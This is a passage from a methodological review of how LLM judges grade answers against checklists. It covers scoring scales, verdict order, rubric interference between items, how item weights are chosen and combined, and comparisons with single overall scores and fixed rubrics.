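| Judge | Macro F1, two levels | Macro F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
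| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks second with two levels and last with three, so it seems to draw the line between "partially" and "not satisfied" in a different place from the annotators. The annotators had little trouble with the middle level. Pairs of them reached a kappa of 0.841 using all three levels, before their disagreements were resolved. Their definition was clear. A report partly satisfies an item if it covers a substantive part of the requirement but omits an essential detail, and merely mentioning the topic earns no credit. Partial credit is therefore not inherently ambiguous, at least for factual items like these.

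Huang and colleagues store the three-level verdicts and merge them only when calculating scores. This is sensible because nobody can later recover a distinction that the judge never made. Merging loses information about near misses. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered the three systems' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points but didn't change their ranking.

Finer scales produce more near misses. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot set, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on the one yes-or-no item, which concerned factual accuracy. On four graded items, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but came within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against concluding that yes-or-no items are more reliable in general, because one item isn't enough to separate the effect of the scale from that of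 the subject. Also, a language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels.

### Ratings as a training signal

Rating items on a scale may be better for training than giving yes-or-no verdicts, even when it is no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions, using checklist scores as the reward. The judge gave yes-or-no verdicts in one set of runs and rated each item from 0 to 10 in the other. A stronger model then graded the trained models on four test sets. Ratings gave the better result in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but only three of eight with the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

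The likely reason is ties. The training method has the model write eight answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing. With yes-or-no verdicts, 26% to 38% of the pairs of answers in a group were tied. For example, two supplement protocols that each meet three of five equally weighted items tie at 0.6, even if one handles dropouts far better than the other. A rating can separate them, and in every setting ratings reduced the share of ties.

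GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when giving ratings than when giving yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, even though its ratings trained the better models. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because only ratings can get partial credit. A rating of 7, for example, counts as 90% accurate when the correct rating is 8. The correct answers come from three stronger language models, not from people, and one of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the trained models.

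The evidence for ratings is modest. They won 10 of 16 comparisons, but chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 23% of the time, and several of the differences are smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Their seven wins out of eight with the stronger judge are better evidence. Ratings look like the better choice for training with a capable judge, but "no" with a reason is more useful than "6 out of 10" to a researcher who wants to know whether the blinding is sound.

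### Explanation before or after the verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge does better if it explains its reasoning before it decides. They switched the order of the explanation and the decision in the judge's reply, and also tried a version with no explanation.

Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation produced the best trained model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons. The benefit came mainly with the weak judge, Qwen2.5-3B, for which verdict-first was best or tied in all eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, it was best or tied in only four of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge often writes a faulty explanation and then gives a verdict that matches it. If the judge decides first, the faulty explanation can't affect the verdict.

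Verdict-first judges were also the most accurate in five of eight settings. They gave more "yes" verdicts than judges that explained first, so they correctly passed more items that answers had met but also wrongly passed more that answers had failed. This makes them poorly suited to grading the supplement protocol, where the judge needs to notice that the nurse has the key.

An explanation written after the verdict may also be less informative. In seven of eight settings, GPT-OSS-120B rated explanations as supporting the verdict more often when the verdict came first. This is the expected result if the judge is justifying a decision it has already made, so an explanation that supports the verdict is weak evidence of why the judge reached it. Rao and Callison-Burch also regard such explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review.

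Sharma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both put the verdict first in the judge's reply, and neither team reports trying the other order. The order probably matters little for strong judges, particularly models that reason at length before replying, but it is worth testing for a small, cheap judge, with a separate count of the failed items it catches.

### Judging one item or the whole list

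DRBench Pro has about 306 items per task, so scoring each item separately would take about 306 judge calls per report. Huang and colleagues use a prompt that accepts several items at once, but items scored together may affect one another's scores.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect rubric interference. A judge has it if its verdict on an item depends on which other items are in the prompt. The answer stays the same throughout, so this is different from position bias between two answers. The researchers used four tests:

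- **Expansion** compares the verdict on an item judged alone with the verdict on the same item judged as part of the full list.
- **Subsetting** compares verdicts from a short list with verdicts from a longer list that contains it.
- **Reordering** shuffles the list.
- **Noise** adds items that belong to unrelated conversations.

The next table shows the results of expansion for four judges. HealthBench has medical conversations with yes-or-no items, and ResearchQA has scientific questions with items graded on five levels. "All items" is the share of answers for which every verdict was the same in both modes.

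| Judge | HealthBench: single items | HealthBench: all items | ResearchQA: single items | ResearchQA: all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% | 77.4% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% | 76.8% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% | 71.1% | 12% |

The 36% for Qwen3-32B makes the judge look less consistent than it is. The judge changed only about one verdict in nine, but each answer has up to ten items, so a few scattered changes are enough to leave most lists with at least one changed verdict. The HealthBench test set also has only 50 answers, so 36% means 18 of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 50%.

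On ResearchQA, the largest judge's ratings were no more stable than those of the smaller judges. Longer lists made ratings less stable. Qwen3-32B's ratings moved by an average of 0.20 points when it judged two items together and 0.36 points when it judged eight. Shuffling the list left every rating unchanged for only 21% to 30% of answers, depending on the judge. Anyone who freezes a checklist should therefore also fix the order of its items.

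In one example, Qwen3-14B rated a short answer about managing ethical problems in business on three items, one of which was whether reliable evidence supported the answer. When it judged that item alone, it gave 3 out of 5 and commented that the idea was accurate but lacked a citation. When it judged all three items together, it gave the evidence item 2 and commented that the answer provided no evidence at all, while the rating for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

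The changes partly cancel out in the total. On ResearchQA, the totals from separate and joint scoring correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 across answers. Interference is therefore a bigger problem for finding out what is wrong with an answer than for ranking answers.

The researchers argue that the changes are not random, because each judge's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when they repeated a test with a different random seed. This is weaker evidence if the repeats used the same settings as the main experiments, where the models always chose the most probable next token, because changing the seed would then have almost no effect. The steady rise with the length of the list is better evidence of a real effect.

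### Training a judge to ignore the other items

The proposed remedy trains a judge to grade each item in a list as if it were the only one. The judge first grades the whole list, and a program cuts its output into one piece per item. A copy of the model, which changes only slowly during training, then reads each piece with just that item in its prompt. Training pushes the judge's word-by-word predictions towards the copy's. A further term in the training objective preserves the format of the verdicts. The researchers also shuffle the items and sometimes add irrelevant ones. The method needs no human labels.

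On ResearchQA, the share of answers with identical verdicts rose from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 42% for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B didn't improve.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and the method assumes that a judge's verdict on an item is better when it judges the item alone. The paper's comparison with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench casts some doubt on this assumption. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of items when it judged them together and on only 72.9% when it judged them alone. Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while the two larger judges agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged items alone. After training, Qwen3-8B's agreement in joint scoring fell to 73.1%. GPT-4.1 is also a judge and may be wrong, but the researchers acknowledge that related items can provide useful context and that their method can't distinguish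 helpful context from harmful context.

Two other studies measured how joint scoring affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found lower accuracy in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B became more lenient at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and the middle, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed changes on research reports, but on coding records every judge they tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points.

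Joint scoring is therefore a reasonable way to save judge calls when ranking research reports with a strong judge. Separate scoring is safer for small judges, for very long documents, and whenever someone will act on the individual verdicts. Sunkavalli's essay experiment, where separate calls halved the halo effect, also supports separate scoring.

### Items that judges disagree about

Some items are harder to judge than others, regardless of the scoring scale or the number of judge calls. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded three research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 yes-or-no items written by experienced researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged every item separately, producing 5,586 verdicts.

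The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the items, but their kappa was only moderate, at 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the items that called for critical analysis and on 14% to 15% of those that asked for a list or for depth. These groups are rough because Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the items by keyword, and an item could belong to more than one group.

Gemini was the more lenient judge:

| System | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
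|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini DeepResearch's lead over OpenAI DeepResearch was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. The Gemini judge gave its own family's system the smaller lead, so there is no sign of self-preference. In the original ResearcherBench study, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, OpenAI's system led by 0.01. The moderate agreement on individual items is thus enough to place Grok3 DeepSearch last, but not to rank systems with close scores.

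Judges' disagreements with human labels follow a pattern similar to their disagreements with each other, which don't show which judge is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that judges differed from people at a slightly higher rate on items about references and about combining information from several sources, and at a lower rate on items marked as mandatory. In Peng and colleagues' data, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on formatting items and 86.4 on items about logic. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 95.6 on both, so not every judge is weaker on logic.

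More specific wording, of the kind OpenBioRQ requires, would make some of these items easier to judge, but a protocol with a different but equally good criticism could then fail. A few open-ended items are probably worth keeping in a research checklist despite the disagreement, though a person should check the verdicts on them.

### What the judge cannot see

All of these accuracy figures measure how well a judge reads the report. A judge can tell from a research report whether it says that a sleeping pill increases the clearance of waste from the brain and whether it cites a paper for that claim, but not whether the paper supports it. Huang and colleagues tell their judge to use no outside knowledge, which makes its verdicts more reproducible but requires it to give credit for a well-described source that doesn't support the claim.

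Peng and colleagues' benchmark has the same limit because it leaves out items that depended on missing external information. The top score of 94.7 on research reports therefore measures how well a judge compares a report with an item, and is not evidence that the judge can check facts.

In Jeong's separate audit of the citations in OpenBioRQ answers, one LLM judge found that 15.9% of the citations that led to a real paper did not support the claim. A second judge put the share at 10.6%. The judges' disagreement shows that even this narrower check is uncertain, but both rates are high. If citations fail independently, an answer with ten citations to real papers has an 82% chance of containing at least one that does not support its claim at the higher rate, and a 67% chance at the lower one. The checklist's item on real evidence did not reliably catch such citations.

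Reports from commercial research systems can contain far more than ten citations. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis in which Gemini's system produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy and Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy, so about 21 of Gemini's citations were faulty and 3 of Perplexity's. A checklist item that asks for broad use of sources would favour Gemini.

One remedy is to show the judge more, such as the record of the system's searches and the pages it opened, but longer material is harder to judge. In Peng and colleagues' study, the human annotators and all but one of the 18 judges scored lower on the coding records, which include every tool call, than on the much shorter research reports. The coding items were also of a different kind, so length may not be the only reason.

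It seems better to split the work between two judges. One can compare the report with the checklist, while the other receives a single claim and the passage cited for it, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. If the passage is missing or behind a paywall, the judge needs a way to report this. A judge that can only answer yes or no has to guess, and its guess looks the same in the results as a verdict based on evidence. Autorubric provides a "cannot assess" verdict, and its user decides whether such an item drops out of the score, gets partial credit or counts as a failure.

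## How weights turn item scores into one score

After the judge has scored every item, a program combines the scores into one number. It usually takes a weighted average, as ACE does, called S below. Because the average divides by the total weight, S stays on the same scale as the item scores, and only the ratios between weights matter. Weights of 9, 6, 3 and 2 give the same S as 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the weights on ACE's hypergraph checklist.

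Suppose a judge uses that checklist to rate two answers. Answer A is plain but fairly sound, and answer B is polished but unsound.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 0.45 | 5 | 3 |
| Technical accuracy | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 4 | 6 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 3 | 9 |
| Score with these weights | | 4.35 | 4.05 |
| Score with equal weights | | 4.00 | 5.25 |

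A's lead here depends on the weights. If the generator had given rigour 0.40 and clarity 0.15, B would have won by 4.35 to 4.25, and it is hard to say which set of weights is right. If all weights are positive, changing them can reverse a result only when each answer scores higher than the other on at least one item.

Adding a near-duplicate item has the same effect as increasing the original item's weight. Suppose the generator adds "Well organised and easy to read", also with a weight of 0.10. The judge will probably repeat its clarity ratings of 3 and 9. The total weight is now 1.10, and B wins by 4.50 to 4.23 because clarity counts for 18% of the score instead of 10%. With equal weights, B's lead grows, and the scores are 6.0 and 3.8. In a similar example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), an answer that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours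 loses to a less informative one whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping items.

### Faults, pass marks and mandatory items

A plain weighted average cannot subtract points for faults, so Sharma and colleagues give faults negative weights and divide the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights alone. A perfect answer still scores 1, but the lowest possible score is below zero. OpenBioRQ's "must avoid" items instead earn points when the answer avoids the fault, so their weights belong in the denominator.

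Suppose the checklist for the supplement trial gives 5 points for random assignment, 3 for justifying the number of volunteers and 2 for a plan to handle dropouts. It also lists a 5-point fault for revealing which capsules are placebos. The negative-weight rule divides by 10 and the inverted rule divides by 15.

| Protocol | Negative weight | Negative weight, limited to 0–1 | Inverted item |
|---|---|---|---|
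| Meets everything, no fault | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets everything, reveals the placebos | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Blank page | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Meets nothing, reveals the placebos | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On a single checklist, the first and last rules rank answers in the same order, because inverting the faults adds the same constant to every total. Averages over many tasks can still differ, since some checklists list more faults than others. Inverted items also give credit to a blank answer, which would earn 5 of the 18 points on OpenBioRQ's glymphatic checklist.

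Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric keeps scores between 0 and 1, so a harmful answer can score the same as a blank one. If a checklist contains only faults, there are no positive weights to divide by, so the score starts at 1 and falls by the fraction of the total fault weight that the answer incurs. If the user chooses to skip items that the judge cannot assess, Autorubric also leaves their weights out of the denominator. Two answers to the same task may then have different denominators, and an answer too vague to assess on a difficult item avoids losing marks for it.

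Fault items, or negative criteria, seem to bring a model's judgments closer to human ones. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), a study of the Yuanbao search engine, compared a model's choices with human choices on 2,000 pairs of search result sets. Removing the negative criteria lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points.

A pass mark turns each score into 0 or 1, so the average over tasks becomes the share of tasks solved. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 research tasks from daily life and work, reports an average score of 63.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored below 50% on 41 tasks, so with a pass mark of 50% it would have solved 80% of them. That pass mark would count a score of 49% as 0 and scores of 51% and 95% both as 1.

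Using an average or a pass mark does not make any single item essential. Sharma and colleagues reserve weights of 4 and 5 for mandatory items, without which an answer is "fundamentally flawed", but add these items up like all the others. On a checklist of 26 items with an average weight of 3, failing one mandatory item lowers the score by at most 5 of 78 points, or 6%.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured this weakness on 60 expert-written checklists for professional and command-line tasks. They counted an item as core if most of a panel considered it essential. An answer that failed only the core item with the smallest weight would keep an average of 95% of the score.

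The alternative is a rule that no other merit can offset:

score = S if the answer meets every mandatory item, and 0 otherwise

The denominator stays the same, but an answer now gets either 0 or at least the mandatory items' share of the weight. Some graders might prefer to cap the score at, say, 0.4 when an answer fails a mandatory item, instead of setting it to 0. In the two-answer example, requiring a rating of at least 4 for rigour would rule out B, whatever the weights.

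Such a rule makes each mistake by the judge more harmful. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of met items, independently of one another, then 19% of sound answers will get a zero when four items are mandatory. A superfluous mandatory item can also cause almost every sound answer to fail, as in Asgari and colleagues' cloud study. Mandatory items should therefore be few, and an expert should approve each one. For the supplement trial, blinding is an obvious choice because the protocol must be double-blind.

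### Who sets the weights

ACE's generator sets the weights, and nobody checks them. In LifeSearch, the annotators who write the items also give each one a weight between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1. They separately label each item "must have" or "nice to have". The judge receives that label, but only the numerical weight enters the calculation. In ResearchRubrics, experts choose weights from a scale of −5 to 5 whose levels have descriptions, from "critically detrimental" to "critically important". Descriptions like these should help different people use the numbers in the same way.

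Weights can also come from past grades. Rao and Callison-Burch had 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions, with yes-or-no marks on 27 items and total scores from teaching assistants, but no weights. They calculated the weights that best reproduced the totals. These weights were close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. This method needs many human-graded answers to the same question, which a new research task does not have.

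Experts' weights may not reflect importance very well. Aich and colleagues compared the weights on the expert checklists with how many of five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.5, called each item essential. The average rank correlation was only 0.195, and it was negative on 10 of the 48 checklists where they could calculate it. They describe these ten as weighting their criteria backwards, but on some checklists the human experts may have been right and the model wrong. A weak negative correlation on a short checklist can also arise by chance.

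Bad weights are easy to miss in a review. When Aich and colleagues deliberately moved weight from core items to less important ones, 16 of their 17 other measures of checklist quality did not change, because those 16 don't use the weights.

### How much weights matter

There is little evidence that weights make a large difference. In the most direct test, Yang and colleagues kept the items and verdicts the same and changed the weights. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs in which the higher-scoring answer was the one that people preferred or that the benchmark's labels marked as better. Ties count as half.

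| Benchmark | Equal weights | Model assigns weights once | Average of repeated assignments | Correlated items count less | Pairwise comparison of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
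| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

Having a model assign all the weights in one reply, much as ACE does, improved on equal weights by an average of 0.2 points but did worse on two benchmarks. Averaging the weights from several replies added 1.5 points.

The best results came from Yang and colleagues' own method, which added 1.3 to 4.2 points. GPT-4.1 compares every pair of items in both orders. If one item wins both times, it counts as more important, and its weight should be a fixed multiple of the other's. For example, if the multiple is 2, and rigour beats both completeness and clarity while those two tie, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. When the comparisons aren't fully consistent, the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios gives compromise weights. If they are too inconsistent, GPT-4.1 reconsiders them once.

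A four-item checklist needs 12 calls for this and a 26-item checklist needs 650, though only once per task. The gains may also be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the multiple and the reconsideration threshold separately for each benchmark. Some of the gain could come simply from breaking ties, which are common when all items have equal weight.

Better weights may matter more in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models with checklist scores as the reward and tested each on five measures. The pairwise weights beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 23.5% with pairwise weights and 19.1% with equal weights.

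Other studies found smaller effects. In *From Relevance to Utility*, replacing the weights with equal ones lowered agreement with people from 79.3% to 79.0%, a net change of about six pairs in 2,000.

Changing the weights hardly affects rankings of whole systems either. *ReFigBench* (2026) uses a fixed rubric of five qualities to grade how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. It tried twelve sets of weights, and each resulting ranking of ten systems had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) tried four alternatives to its own weighting and always got the same order, but it ranked only three agents.

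First place can be less secure when many systems compete. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard of more than 4,500 models that averages six benchmarks, much like a checklist with six items. Moderate random changes to the weights produced a different leader 19% of the time. Removing one benchmark that nearly duplicated another moved the leader down to fourth. Overall, the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weights did. The same is probably true of checklists, so an expert with limited time should look for missing and duplicate items before adjusting the weights.

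### RACE: scoring a report against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines generated weights with a reference report. Its method, RACE, starts from four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. For each task, the judge model generates several sets of weights for these dimensions, and RACE averages them. The model then writes weighted criteria within each dimension. A criterion's share of the total score is its weight times its dimension's weight, so a criterion with a weight of 0.3 in a dimension with a weight of 0.4 counts for 12%.

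The judge reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. RACE calculates a weighted average S for each and then a relative score:

RACE = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A score of 0.5 means the report is as good as the reference. If the reference had a weighted average of 6, answers A and B from the earlier example would get 0.420 and 0.403. Du and colleagues multiply the scores by 100 and liken RACE scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100. The comparison is a little generous, since a report that scores 45 has only 82% of the reference's weighted average.

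The relative score corrects for some differences in severity. If a harsh judge halves every rating, the system's and the reference's averages both halve and the score stays the same, but if the judge subtracts two points from every rating, the score changes. A difficult task also lowers a system's average less when the reference does badly on it too.

Du and colleagues added the reference because judges tended to give uniformly high scores to reports they read alone. They tested this on 50 Chinese tasks, with reports from four agents and three expert graders per task. RACE agreed with the experts on which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 66.6% without the reference and to 71.1% without any weights. With six pairs of reports and three experts per task, these percentages fit 642, 599 and 640 agreements out of 900, so the weights produced a net gain of two agreements.

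The gain from the reference probably comes from letting the judge compare two reports, not from the division. If the reference's average stayed the same, the division could not change how two reports on the same task rank. But the judge scores the reference again each time and may rate it differently depending on the report beside it. Presentation order also matters, since swapping the two reports lowered agreement to 69.6%.

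RACE scores depend on the reference report rather than an absolute standard, so replacing an outdated reference makes old and new results incomparable. The scale also compresses differences at the top. A report with twice the reference's average gets 0.67, while one with three times that average gets 0.75.

The choice of reference may also favour some systems. Du and colleagues took their references from Gemini's deep research system and used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The research system came first, with 48.9. It may have been the best, but a preference for its style would produce the same result. A reference can also lead the judge to mark down a sound alternative, such as the crossover design.

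The relative score can mislead someone who needs to know whether a protocol is sound. A protocol that reveals which capsules are placebos can still get 0.5 if the reference has the same flaw. It would help to publish the report's own weighted average, which RACE already calculates, next to its relative score.

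## Comparison with a single overall score and with a fixed rubric

A checklist usually takes more work to apply than an overall score or a short fixed rubric, so it is worth using only if it improves the grading. It might make different LLM judges' grades more similar, bring their grades closer to people's, or rank whole systems more accurately. These improvements don't always occur together. For example, two judges that both reward length will give similar but wrong grades, and a judge that often misgrades single answers can still rank systems correctly.

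Most of the head-to-head tests used summaries or chat. For *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 12 judge models grade news summaries and chatbot dialogue. They are a different team from the one behind FinAutoRubric. The table shows this study alongside the other relevant ones.

| Study | What it graded | What it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Jeong | Answers to unsolved research questions | Frozen checklists and ratings on abstract dimensions |
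| Huang and colleagues | Research reports | Ways of combining the same checklist verdicts |
| *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* | Consulting research | Task-specific checks and a fixed rubric, both applied by people |
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries and dialogue | Detailed yes/no questions and ratings |
| Wei and colleagues | Chat | Generated checklists, six fixed questions and overall scores |
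| Furuhashi and colleagues | Short instruction-following tasks | Grading with and without checklists |

### Agreement between judges

OpenBioRQ reports the largest gain in agreement between judges on research questions. The Spearman correlation between LLM judges was 0.35 when they rated answers on a few abstract dimensions, using a continuous scale, and 0.82 when they used frozen checklists. Squaring these correlations shows that one judge's ranking accounts for about 12% of the variation in another's in the first case and 67% in the second.

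Jeong attributes the higher agreement to freezing the checklists, but the abstract dimensions were presumably the same for every judge too. The checklists also had more specific criteria and only three possible verdicts per item, and either change could have raised agreement. Separating these causes would take further tests, such as having each judge write its own checklist. Jeong has also deferred any comparison with human experts, so it is not known whether the grades are better or only more consistent across judges.

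CheckEval examines in more detail how the form of the questions affects agreement. For each quality, such as the fluency of a summary, people chose narrower aspects and wrote three to five yes/no questions. GPT-4o expanded these into 20 to 35 questions, including one about whether the summary spells proper nouns correctly. The score is the share of questions the judge answers yes. Every summary gets the same questions, so CheckEval is in effect a detailed fixed rubric. It tests whether specific yes/no questions work better than ratings, but it can't show whether each task needs its own list.

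Lee and colleagues compared it with G-Eval and with SEEval, a similar method in which the judge writes an explanation before giving a rating. The next table shows agreement among judges as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. To see how much the number of rating categories affects agreement, they also converted G-Eval's ratings to yes or no, once counting the middle rating as yes and once as no. The middle column gives the average kappa for the two conversions.

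| Judges and texts | G-Eval ratings | Ratings converted to yes/no | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, summaries | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Three large open models, summaries | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Three best judges, summaries | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| All 12, dialogue | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models, dialogue | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Three best judges, dialogue | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

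On summaries, conversion closes more than half the gap to CheckEval in kappa for the stronger judges. On dialogue, the three best judges agree equally well under both methods. ("Best" means closest to human ratings, so the three judges differ between methods.) These kappas don't support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a large gap remains in every group after conversion.

G-Eval's ratings look much worse on the paper's Krippendorff's alpha than on its kappa. For the large models on dialogue, G-Eval's alpha is 0.01 and its kappa is 0.51. The two statistics should be almost equal when the data are complete and the categories are unordered, and for CheckEval they are. For G-Eval they remain just as far apart after the ratings are converted to yes/no, and the paper doesn't explain why. Kappa is the safer basis for comparison, and it shows a real advantage for detailed questions, though a smaller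 one than alpha does.

RocketEval provides similar evidence from ten small LLM judges that each ranked 12 chat models. When the judges gave overall scores, the correlation between two judges' rankings averaged 0.32 and was negative for some pairs, as low as −0.38. When they used generated checklists, the average was 0.87. However, fitting accounts for some of this agreement, because the comparison used a version of RocketEval that fits every judge's verdicts to the same kind of target, existing grades.

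### Agreement with people

On agreement with human ratings, CheckEval's average advantage is clear but uneven. The figures are Spearman correlations for single summaries or dialogue responses.

| Judge | Summaries: G-Eval | Summaries: CheckEval | Dialogue: G-Eval | Dialogue: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
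| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Most of the gain comes from judges that did badly with ratings. Mistral-Large, the best judge overall, hardly improved. The test may also understate how well ratings can work, because Lee and colleagues took one rating per quality and left out G-Eval's usual averaging over possible scores. Averaging three ratings changed nothing, but they tried this only with Mistral-Large on dialogue, where ratings already did almost as well as the checklist.

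How well a checklist works also depends on the quality of the text being graded. Among summaries that people had rated 3 or higher for fluency, CheckEval's average correlation with human fluency ratings was 0.34, against 0.16 for G-Eval. Among poor dialogue responses, the yes/no questions about groundedness (use of the supplied facts) often produced uniformly low scores, which didn't separate bad responses from very bad ones. This is a concern for research tasks, because many systems still do poorly on them.

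RocketEval's main test compares a generated checklist with both of the simpler methods. A small model judges each item of GPT-4o's checklist in a separate call. Small judges are erratic: Qwen2-1.5B gave conflicting answers to more than half of the questions when asked three times. Wei and colleagues therefore use the judge's probabilities for the two answers:

item score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

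If the judge gives yes a probability of 0.6 and no a probability of 0.2, the item scores 0.75. The answer's score is the average over all items, so an item has less influence when the judge's probabilities for yes and no are close.

The fixed rubric consisted of six questions adapted from the standard MT-Bench grading prompt, about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. For the overall score, the judge wrote an analysis and then gave a mark from 1 to 10. The table shows how often each method matched people's choice between two chat answers. Ties were allowed, so random choice would match a third of the time.

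| Judge | Overall score | Six fixed questions | Generated checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 54.7% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |
| Average of all 13 | 43.5% | 43.4% | 56.6% |

The generated checklist did better than the single overall score with all 13 judges, and better than the fixed rubric with 12 of them. Two people agreed 64.7% of the time, and the best small judges came close to that rate.

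A strong judge may not gain as much from the checklists. GPT-4o agreed with people 66.6% of the time with overall scores alone, and Llama 3-70B agreed 64.8% of the time without writing an analysis first. Wei and colleagues didn't test either model with the checklists. In RubricBench, too, most recent judges did only a few points better with a checklist they had written themselves than with no checklist.

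RocketEval's checklists could also contain the correct answer, whereas the six fixed questions gave the small judges no information about the task. Using GPT-4o's written analysis instead of its own also helped Qwen2-7B, raising its agreement with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades on WildBench from 45.3% to 60.3%, almost matching GPT-4o's 60.7%. RocketEval's advantage over a fixed rubric would probably shrink on unsolved research questions, because there is no known correct answer to put in the checklist.

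### The evidence against using checklists everywhere

Furuhashi and colleagues started from the idea that a judge needs a checklist only when it is unsure. Each of their eight judges first graded everything ten times without a checklist. In pairwise comparison, uncertainty was the number of votes for the less popular answer, so a 7–3 split counted as 3. In direct scoring, where the judge gives a single answer a mark from 1 to 5, it was the standard deviation of the ten marks. The judge then used a checklist only when its uncertainty reached a threshold.

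The pairwise test used 885 pairs of answers from LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark that includes pairs designed to mislead judges. Selective use of checklists brought a significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of eight judges and six kinds of checklist. GPT-4o and Gemma 2-9B improved with all six kinds, Qwen2.5-7B with five and Qwen2.5-32B with three. The other four judges didn't improve significantly with any. The researchers tried five thresholds and don't describe choosing among them on separate data, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

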